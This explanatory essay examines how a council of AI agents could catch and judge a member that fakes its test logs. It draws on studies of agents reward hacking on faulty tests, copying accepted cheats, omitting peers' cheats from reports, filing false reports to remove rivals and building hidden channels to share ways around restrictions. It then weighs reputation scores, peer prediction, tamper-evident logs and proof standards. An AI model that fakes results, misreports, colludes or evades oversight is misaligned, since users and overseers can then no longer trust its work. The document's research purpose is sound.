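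Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap. Giving one coder responsibility for the whole system's safety and permission to change any file worked better, though not on every model. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with written safety requirements.

The harm here came from the team's joint product, so there was no offender to accuse. The same thing could still easily happen in the code library, because if all seven agents are allowed to inspect G's tests but none is required to, each can assume that another will.

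### Which agents report a cheating peer

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested what agents do when a named teammate breaks a rule. They gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that the agents could not complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. All three agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers scripted a fourth member. They randomly chose whether it would confess in the team chat to writing the expected answer into its code, say that it had left the test failing and explain why, or stay silent. Half the teams also learned that a human auditor would review the chat.

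Each agent finished by writing a report to its user. The last column below shows how many of those reports mentioned the confessed cheat.

| Model | Read the scripted member's message | Cheated after the confession | Reported the cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 0% | 90% without an auditor, 97% with one |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 98% | At most 20% |
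| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 98% | At most 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 77% | At most 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85% | 90% | At most 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | At most 20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never saw the confession, because it submitted its work as soon as its tests passed, without opening the chat. DeepSeek, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen usually read the confession but left it out of their reports. A company that only counted reports could not tell these cases apart, so it would not know whether an agent needed a reason to read the chat or a reason to report what it had read.

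Across all models, 31 percent of agents that expected an auditor reported the cheat, compared with 29 percent of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. But expecting an auditor raised the share of agents that posted in the chat about their own tasks, which the instructions forbade, from 3.2 to 6.3 percent. Most of these posts flagged the faulty test, and some addressed "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. If so, agents may raise more problems when they know that somebody reads the channel, even if they don't report more peers.

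Agents almost never confronted the cheat directly. Only two, both running Claude Opus, replied to it in the chat, and both urged it to tell its user. So an agent can report a breach upwards without informing its peers. With hardly any agents objecting, some took the confession as permission to cheat. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent of those that read the confession or were in a team with it described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4 percent of those in teams with a silent member. Several called it the team's norm.

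The results don't show whether Claude reports cheating because of a disposition separate from whatever keeps it from cheating. The two models that reported the cheat were also the two that never cheated, and an agent that has just faked its own result has an obvious reason not to report a colleague for doing the same. On a council, G's accusers would then come from the members that don't share its fault.

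Reporting was also easier here than it would be for A. The scripted member confessed, whereas G denies the charge and has logs to support its denial. Every agent had to write a report anyway, and the cheat faced no consequences for being named. Agents might report each other less in a council that can remove members. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that models may assess a fellow agent inaccurately if a poor review could get it shut down.

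### Why the timing of a warning matters

In the DeepMind swarm, the whistleblowers warned their peers about proofs that the grader had already accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated the effect of the warning from the effect of the grader's acceptance. The study had 17 experiments, most on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents again worked on programming problems with one faulty test, under clear instructions not to cheat. Before submitting, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most conditions labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected".

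When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record showed the cheat without a label, the warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

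Warnings were much less effective once the record listed the cheat as accepted. In a direct comparison, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82 percent cheated after the same warning about one marked as accepted. This probably helps explain why the whistleblowers failed at DeepMind, where the system added each fake to the library as an accepted proof before anyone could object.

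Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

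This suggests that the council should keep G's changes out of the shared code library until it has heard A's accusation, and that A should word its warning carefully. If A posts G's method to all seven members as proof, some of them may learn the trick, so A should send the details only to the checker. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

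Vaid's warnings identified a bad test, not a cheating teammate. An accusation that names G might work better, because the others would realize they could be accused next. It might work worse if they side with G. We can't tell which from the experiments.

### A channel that somebody reads

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose four parts for a working reporting channel: monitoring for breaches, authorised channels for reporting them, screening of reports, and protection against both retaliation and abuse. The DeepMind swarm had an open library where agents could spot breaches and an address where they could report them, but it had no screening and no protection against retaliation or abuse.

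In this design, a report normally goes first to an internal compliance body. If the matter is urgent or that body doesn't act within set limits, the report can move up to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. The system replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym. Only designated investigators can look up the real name, and every look-up is logged. The escalation steps are meant to prevent "random snitching", such as an agent emailing the authorities on its own initiative.

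Slavkovik and colleagues developed this escalation process for reports about the company that made the agent. They consider reports about other agents the hardest to justify, because it isn't clear how much one agent can know about another. But the process would work fairly well in a council. Agent A could file a report with the council, and if no member opened the case within an hour, the report would go automatically to a person at the company. Prover-beta had no second place to send its report.

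The screening is harder to transfer. A report passes only if it is coherent and no reliable evidence contradicts it. If the council treats G's log as reliable, it will reject A's true accusation before anyone has rerun a test. A council therefore shouldn't refuse a hearing because of evidence the accused supplied.

Paglieri and colleagues argue against stopping agents from talking to one another, even though the cheat spread through the same library and messages that the whistleblowers used. The Indian Express reports that they recommend open channels that people monitor, because they expect agents without a legitimate channel to build hidden ones. Clark describes one such case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were only supposed to read the internet but left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, partly to share ways around their restrictions.

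Hidden channels may also escape the notice of the agents most likely to object. Anderson, writing while outside investigations were still under way, suggested this might be why no agent seemed to have reported the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent was unlikely to find the secret message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. At DeepMind, by contrast, any agent that browsed the library could come across the fakes.

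Another option is to assign the job of reporting to particular agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes two kinds of dedicated whistleblower. One is an ordinary member that earns a bounty whenever an overseer verifies its report. The other takes no part in the group's work and is rewarded only for detecting collusion. This observer has no work of its own to protect, and it can't assume that somebody else is watching. The bounty is riskier because it also gives a member a motive to accuse the innocent, although paying only for verified reports limits this.

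### Can a council count on its members?

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that groups of modern language models "already harbor the foundations of self-governance" and lack only the institutions to use them. The whistleblowers' behaviour partly supports this. Nobody assigned them the role, and they tried several things a council would want its members to do, including auditing the evidence and proposing remedies.

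The conclusion is too broad for a study of one model. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, a different Gemini model cheated in nearly every episode and seldom reported the confessed cheat. The tasks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat whistleblowing as common to modern models. Reporting could be a trait of particular models, as the gap between Claude and the rest suggests.

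The DeepMind swarm is evidence against that reading, because identical copies of one model became exploiters, converts and whistleblowers. The copies differed in their assigned personas, what they had seen and how many problems they had lost. The differences between models also vary from one experiment to the next. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most plausibly, a model's training makes it more or less likely to report, but the situation can still change the outcome a good deal.

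A council can tolerate fairly low rates of reporting because one member with good judgment can bring a case alone, even though it could easily lose a vote. Suppose each of the six other members would independently report G with a probability of 20 percent. The chance that at least one reports is then 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 percent. At 5 percent each, it is 26 percent. If the six are copies that all react the same way, the chance stays at 20 or 5 percent no matter how many there are. Seating one member that reports 90 percent of breaches would raise the chance to at least 90 percent, provided that member sees the evidence.

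The company would have to measure these rates on its own council, because rates from another experiment may not carry over. Following Ozer and colleagues, it could have a scripted member admit to faking a test, then check who read the message, who warned the others and who filed an accusation. A second drill with a forged log and no confession would come closer to G's case. Either drill could overestimate how often members report, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may be more conscientious than usual.

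## False accusations and the accuser's credibility

A council whose members report one another will also receive false reports, because competing members can use accusations to remove rivals. Suppose the company gives more computing time to the agents with the most accepted changes. A then gains if the council removes G, whether or not G faked its tests, and G also loses its vote.

An accusation can do harm even if the council never acts on it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused coding agents of mistakes in correct work. The agents couldn't confirm or refute the charge themselves, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. Instead, across 14 recent models, they damaged the work in up to 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding the evidence that supported it. An innocent G might likewise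 respond to A's charge by breaking tests that worked.

### Reporting rivals to remove them

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied false reports in three simulated environments where agents compete and can report one another for breaking the rules:

- **Social media marketing.** Each agent writes posts to advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post. The rules forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
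- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose between the answers. The rules forbid harmful content and privacy violations.
- **Fishery.** Agents catch fish from a shared lake, where the stock grows back unless they take too much. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made one kind of bad agent by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which were unrelated to the three environments or to reporting. They made the good agents by fine-tuning the same model on good advice and secure code. They made three other kinds of bad agent with prompts instead. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, another also urged them to find ways to remove rivals, and the third explicitly told them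 to use reports to remove rivals.

At first, any report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents. Agents that had broken no rules were removed almost as fast as those that had. One bad agent decided to report a competitor with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened rivals or asked other agents to join them in reporting another agent.

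In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not, whereas overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so agents in the fishery benefit from reporting the real offenders. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing an innocent agent would also leave more fish for the others. Agents whose prompt told them to win at all costs made far more false reports in the fishery, and within three rounds most of the group was gone.

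The false reports also appeared with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B, and increased when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the amount of bad training data. The number of competitors made no clear difference, so a small council may not be any safer than a large one.

Two details of the set-up could have inflated the count of false reports. In early trials of the chatbot environment, agents rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Good and bad agents received the same reminder, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have given them the idea of making false reports. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model to decide which agents had broken a rule. It missed 20 to 24 percent of the offenders that a stronger model identified, so some of the "false" reports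 were probably true.

### From instant removal to a reliability score

Ye and Steinhardt call the rule of instant removal Naive, and they tested four ways to improve on it. The simplest, Checked, sends each report to a checker, a very small language model that reads the accused agent's public actions from the last three rounds and the accuser's stated reason. The system removes the accused only if the checker finds a clear violation. Checked stops many false accusations, but every report requires a check, and there is no penalty for lying, so an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

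Backfire removes the accuser if the checker rejects its report. This gets rid of persistent liars quickly, but it punishes honest mistakes just as harshly. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that G faked its tests, and the checker is right 80 percent of the time. The checker then has a 26 percent chance of rejecting A's report (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). An agent trying to keep its place might stay silent, and many models seldom report a cheating peer even when reporting has no downside for them.

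RepVote lets the accuser stay but changes how much its reports count. Each agent has a reliability score:

reliability = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α and β set the starting score. Ye and Steinhardt use α = 2 and β = 1, so every agent starts at 2/3, as if it had two confirmed reports and one rejected.

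When one agent reports another, the system adds the accuser's score to a running total for the accused. It calls the checker when the total reaches 2/3, so a newcomer's first report is enough. After one rejected report, the newcomer's score falls to 2/4, and its next accusation leads to a check only if another report adds to the total. An agent that keeps lying loses influence, and its reports trigger fewer checks.

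RepVote's weakness is reputation laundering, where an agent files true reports to offset its false ones. If a share p of its reports is false, its score settles at 1 − p. An agent that lies in fewer than a third of its reports can therefore keep its score above 2/3 indefinitely, and the system will check each false report as readily as a newcomer's. A false report removes an innocent member only if the checker wrongly confirms it, so the score limits how many attempts a liar gets.

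EscRepVote makes two changes to the formula. The first makes the penalty asymmetric, so that a rejected report counts k times as much against the score as before, with k = 3 in the main experiments. An agent that lies half the time then settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5, but one that lies in fewer than one report in seven can still stay above 2/3. The second change makes the penalty escalate, so that the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The score of an agent that keeps lying at any steady rate then falls towards zero.

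The table compares the three formulas, using α = 2, β = 1 and k = 3. The last column shows how many of an agent's 100 reports can be false without its score ever dropping below 2/3, if it files all its true reports first.

| Version | Reliability score | After two valid and two false reports | False reports possible in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepVote | (2 + v) / (3 + v + f) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 33 |
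| With the asymmetric penalty | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f) | 4/11 = 0.36 | 14 |
| EscRepVote, which adds escalation | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)) | 4/14 = 0.29 | 5 |

In a council of seven, few members would file 100 reports. In a series of ten reports, RepVote allows three false ones, and each of the other versions allows one. The asymmetric penalty therefore matters more than escalation in a small council. Ye and Steinhardt found that escalation wasn't enough by itself. In all nine settings they tried, 1 was not the best value of k for EscRepVote.

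These penalties also fall on honest accusers. If the checker believes G's forged log and rejects A's report, A's score drops to 2/6 under EscRepVote. A would then need six confirmed reports before it could trigger another check on its own. This happens because the reliability score, like Johnson's reputation scores, rewards agreement, in this case with the checker.

### How the five mechanisms compare

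Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism against each of the four kinds of bad agent in each environment, eight times per combination. They compared the shares of rule-breakers and innocent agents that each mechanism removed over successive rounds. A mechanism that removes agents at random scores 1. If a mechanism removes both groups at steady rates, a score of 3 means it was three times as likely to remove a rule-breaker as an innocent agent. The best score in each row is in bold.

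| Environment and kind of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, urged to remove rivals | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
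| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, urged to remove rivals | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
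| Fishery, urged to remove rivals | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism was best in all 12 settings. EscRepVote was the most consistent, placing first or second in 11 of them and never scoring below 1.77. It also needed less checking than the Checked mechanism in eight settings, because reports from discredited agents often never reached the checker.

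Backfire did best in five of the six settings where the prompts encouraged agents to remove their rivals. Such agents file many false reports, so the checker soon catches one. But Backfire also has the worst result in the table, 0.72, meaning it removed innocent agents faster than rule-breakers. Good agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the checker sometimes rejects correct ones. Under Backfire, either error gets the accuser removed.

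The scoring may be slightly unfair to Backfire. An agent counts as a rule-breaker only if it broke one of the environment's own rules, so a liar that otherwise behaved well could count as innocent when Backfire removed it. The scores also don't show how many rule-breakers remained. A mechanism that removes 6 percent of rule-breakers and 2 percent of innocent agents can score the same as one that removes 60 percent and 20 percent.

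Small differences in the table probably mean little. Ye and Steinhardt varied k in one chatbot setting, with four runs for each value, and EscRepVote's score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64. They attribute the jumps to chance. EscRepVote still looks like the best default for a council that doesn't know what kind of liars it has. Backfire would make sense only if the company expected blatant abuse and had a much better checker.

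### Scoring reports against other reports

Some accusations are hard for any checker to settle. If A accuses G of careless work, there may be no log or test to prove it either way. Peer prediction is a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody will ever learn the truth. It scores each report by how well it predicts what someone else reports.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why rewarding members for agreeing fails. Its example concerns product reviews, but the same reasoning applies to code. Suppose half of all changes are sound. A sound change looks fine to 85 percent of reviewers, and a careless one looks fine to 45 percent. A member, D, reviews a change and thinks it looks bad. The change is then probably careless, but there is still a 54 percent chance that the next reviewer will call it fine, so if the council rewarded agreement, D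 would do better to say "fine".

Under peer prediction, the system turns D's report into a forecast of what another reviewer, E, will say. If D reports "bad", the forecast gives a 54 percent chance that E says "fine". If D reports "fine", the forecast gives 71 percent. D's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to E's actual report. Given what D saw, the true chance is 54 percent, so D can expect these scores:

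- An honest report of "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- A false report of "fine": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Both scores are penalties, and D gets the smaller one by being honest. D doesn't need to do this arithmetic, as long as it trusts the system to do it correctly.

However, honesty is D's best choice only if E is honest too. If every reviewer says "fine" without looking, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest reviewers average −0.63. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists such alternatives to truth-telling as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the system must know the underlying probabilities in advance. People also don't always respond as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling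 Focal* (2016) describes laboratory research in which participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction rewards.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, adapted the method for communities whose members judge one another's contributions. A randomly chosen committee votes on whether a contribution breaks the rules. Members need tokens to submit their own work. A member that votes against a contribution earns tokens if the committee agrees and loses one if it doesn't, so condemning everything loses tokens on average when the others are honest. If all the members condemn everything, though, none of them gains by being the first to stop. Alechina and colleagues expect honesty to prevail because most members want the rules enforced, but a council with several faulty members can't rely on that.

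Random selection makes collusion difficult in a large community. If ten of 500 volunteers are colluding, the chance that two or more of them land on a committee of ten is below 1.5 percent. In the council of seven, only five members remain once A and G step aside. If two of those five are colluding, a random committee of three has a 30 percent chance of including both, and they would then control the verdict.

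Alechina and colleagues also point out that members can leave and return under a new identity. A discredited accuser could do this to reset its reliability score to 2/3, so the company needs to control which agents can join the council.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a version of peer prediction that discourages blind agreement. A separate language model predicts one agent's answer twice, before and after reading another agent's answer. That other agent's score is the improvement in the prediction. If every agent always says "fine", every score is zero once the predictor has learned to expect that answer.

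Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. In a separate test, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging for weak checkers, but the theoretical guarantees apply only when members lie independently, without colluding.

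Members that make the same mistakes can create a similar problem without planning to. If six agents misread G's forged log in the same way, a report that repeats the misreading helps predict the others' reports and earns a good score. A knows that the tests never ran, but it may expect the log to fool everyone else. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer with separate knowledge of how its peers will see something may tell them what they expect to hear. Peer prediction is therefore a poor fit for whistleblowing, where the accuser often knows something the others don't, and is better suited to routine reviews in which all the members see the same evidence.

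In Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, an accuser can prevail even if every other member disagrees, because the checker examines what the accused did. But the checker also decides which reports count as true when the system updates an accuser's score, so a liar that fools the checker both removes a rival and becomes more credible. The checker reads the accuser's stated reason before it decides, and a liar could write that reason to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the checker directly, but their experiments don't test this.

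## Evidence and the standard of proof

The wording of A's report matters much less if the checker can rerun G's tests. Whether that is possible depends on the charge.

### Charges a council can settle itself

| Charge against G | Proof | Can the council settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G's code fails its tests | Rerun the tests | Yes, if it has the same code and test environment |
| G changed the test file | Read the record of changes | Yes, if G could not have altered the record |
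| G meant to deceive the others | Infer it from G's behaviour | Only as a probability |

A's own charge, that G's tests never ran, is hard to prove because rerunning them now can't show whether they ran before. If they pass, G's code works (unless the tests are empty, as many on EvoMap are), but G may still have submitted it untested with an invented log. If they fail, the log is probably false, though a test can also fail because another part of the library has changed since. To learn whether the tests ran last Tuesday, the council needs a record from that day that G couldn't have written alone.

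Intent is even harder to prove, because a faked log can look identical to one from a broken tool, and G's account of its own motives isn't independent evidence. The company can avoid some of this difficulty by writing rules that don't mention intent. If the rule is "Every change needs a result signed by the company's test server" rather than "No member may deceive the others", the council can check the record instead of inferring a motive. Intent may still matter when the council chooses a penalty, but not when it decides whether G broke the rule.

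### Tamper-evident logs

Computer scientists worked out how to keep such records well before language-model agents existed. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, described a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, don't trust one another. Each node logs every message it sends or receives. It then computes a fingerprint for each entry with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that other data will practically never produce:

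fingerprint k = H(fingerprint k−1, entry k)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing entry 12 changes fingerprint 12 and all later ones. G signs its newest fingerprint and sends it with every message, so a recipient such as B holds a signed commitment to everything in G's log up to that point. If G later produces a log that doesn't match, B can prove that G tampered with it. G also can't invent incoming messages, because the entry for a received message must carry the sender's signature.

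G might try to keep two logs, one to show B and another to show C. To detect this, nodes forward the signed fingerprints they receive from G to its witnesses, a few nodes assigned to audit it. The witnesses ask G for the entries that connect the fingerprints. If G has kept two logs, they won't form a single chain, and the mismatch proves that G kept both.

The witnesses also check what G did by starting a fresh copy of the program G is supposed to run, feeding it the inputs from G's log, and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference, together with G's signature, is evidence that every other node can verify without trusting the witness. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes this as a way to resolve "he-said-she-said situations", where two nodes accuse each other.

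PeerReview treats a node as exposed when there is proof against it, and as suspected when it has failed to answer a message or a request for its log. A suspected node can clear itself by answering, since a slow network may explain the silence. Under the system's assumptions, an honest node never exposes another honest node. To catch every detectable fault, each group made up of a node and its witnesses must include at least one honest node. In a council of seven with at most two faulty members, two witnesses per member are enough.

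Replay assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model's answers usually vary from run to run. The council could log the model's answers as inputs and replay only the predictable parts, such as file changes and tests. It could then check whether G's code produced the results in the log, though not G's reasoning.

Even a perfect log can't show whether information from outside the system is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The log proves that the station sent the report, but checking the wind takes another station or a satellite image. Likewise, if G runs its tests on a machine that nobody else can inspect or reproduce, the log proves only that G reported a pass. A separate test server that G can't control, and that signs its own results, would solve this.

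Logs can also miss collusion. If one member sends an incriminating message to another, who hides it and otherwise behaves normally, the honest members never see the evidence. Logs also can't expose behaviour that the rules allow. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage network whose users declare how much space they will contribute. A user who declares zero breaks no rule, so the network can catch freeloaders only if it sets a minimum. Similarly, a council whose rules accept empty tests can't use its logs to catch a member who submits them.

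### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Sometimes the council has no suspect, as when a library breaks after seven agents have worked on it. Finding the agent and the step responsible is called failure attribution, and researchers have tried to automate it by giving a language model the record of the run.

A wrong statement in the record may repeat an earlier agent's mistake. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent introduced an error by misreading this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer. Guo and colleagues had a model check how agents used the information they received, which improved its accuracy at finding the decisive step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On three sets of runs, checking only the most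 relevant handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them.

The standard test, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. The task is to find the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original experiments, the best method for identifying the agent that made the error was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where it occurred was right 14.2 percent of the time.

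Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do better even without special methods. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got the best results on the full set in *DeFA*. Their method maps which earlier information each step used, then traces errors through the map. The table also includes results from two newer tests, TraceElephant and Who&When Pro.

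| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, short records (9 steps on average) | Claude Opus 5, simply asked | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long records (29 steps on average) | Claude Opus 5, simply asked | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, all records | Tracing errors, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | An agent that searches the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
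| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns from suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | Tracing errors, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row probably overstates how well the method works. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each of which its creators made by inserting an error into a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs where the inserted error turned success into failure. This makes the labels reliable, but the errors seem much easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole record and asked it to find the faulty step, it was right in 70 percent of these runs but only 18 percent of the Who&When runs, where the failures arose naturally.

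Better records help more than reruns. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant from 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. When they removed everything except the agents' outputs, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent in identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 17 percent in identifying the faulty step. They estimate that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably assign blame from the outputs alone. The judging model in these tests was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy on full records fell to 59 percent for agents and 26 percent for steps.

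Some of the remaining disagreement is about what blame means. Suppose G submits broken code and C, the reviewer, approves it. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to C, because the system could still have recovered until C missed the error. Someone else might reasonably blame G. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the task as having several defensible answers.

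A council should therefore use attribution to decide what to investigate. A method that names the right agent 72 percent of the time would blame the wrong one in more than a quarter of failures. These tests also include only runs that some agent made fail, so they don't measure how often a model would accuse an agent when none was at fault. Causing a failure is also different from breaking a rule, since an honest mistake can break the library while a faked test of working code may do no damage. Some newer methods report their uncertainty. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions one that returns a range of suspect steps with a calibrated error rate, which would be more useful to a council than a single name.

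### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5 percent of members misbehave, and a checker flags 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 members, 50 misbehave, and the checker flags 40 of those. It also flags 95 of the 950 innocent members. Only 40 of the 135 flagged members, about 30 percent, are guilty.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and makes it easier to add evidence. Before the check, the odds that G is guilty are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The checker is eight times as likely to flag a guilty member as an innocent one (0.8 / 0.1), so its flag multiplies the odds by eight, making them 8 to 19. If a second checker with the same accuracy makes its errors independently and also flags G, the odds rise to 64 to 19, or 77 percent.

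A second flag adds nothing if the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, because once the first has flagged G, the second will too, whether or not G is guilty. Most pairs of checkers would fall between this case and full independence, because models' errors are partly correlated. In the fourth row below, the second checker repeats the first one's verdict in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest.

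| Evidence against G | Probability that G is guilty |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| One flag | 30% |
| Two flags from checkers with identical errors | 30% |
| Two flags, where the second checker copies the first half the time | 41% |
| Two independent flags | 77% |
| Three independent flags | 96% |
| One flag, then an independent checker clears G | 9% |

Improving the checker could help as much as adding another, but only if the company reduces false positives. When most members are innocent, false positives weaken a flag as evidence more than missed offenders do. If the checker caught every offender but still wrongly flagged 10 percent of innocent members, a flagged member would have a 34 percent chance of being guilty. If it still caught 80 percent of offenders but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of innocent members, that chance would be 81 percent.

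The starting figure of 5 percent applies to a member picked at random, but A had a reason to pick G. Suppose A would report half of all guilty members and 5 percent of innocent ones. A's accusation alone raises the probability that G is guilty to 34 percent, and one independent flag raises it to 81 percent. If A gains from removing rivals and would report 25 percent of innocent members, the same accusation and flag raise it to only 46 percent. These calculations assume that the checker reaches its verdict without relying on A's accusation, because if it mostly trusts A, the council is counting the accusation twice.

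### Setting the standard of proof

How sure the council needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that G is guilty. If the council removes G, it risks wrongly removing an innocent member, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of that error. If it keeps G, the expected cost is p times the cost of keeping a guilty member. Removal is the better choice when

p > cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of keeping a guilty member)

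If wrongly removing a member is four times as bad as wrongly keeping one, the council needs to be at least 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, sure that removal is justified. Two independent flags against G make it only 77 percent sure. At that level, removing G has an expected harm of 0.23 × 4, or 0.92, compared with 0.77 for keeping it, so the council should get a third check.

The ratio depends on the charge and the penalty. If keeping a guilty member is four times as bad as removing an innocent one, perhaps because the guilty member can plant security holes, the threshold drops to 20 percent and one flag is enough. If a short suspension does as much harm when wrongly imposed as when wrongly withheld, the threshold is 50 percent, and two flags would justify suspending G while the third check runs. The company should set these ratios before anyone makes an accusation, because members who already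 know who is accused could choose them to suit the case.

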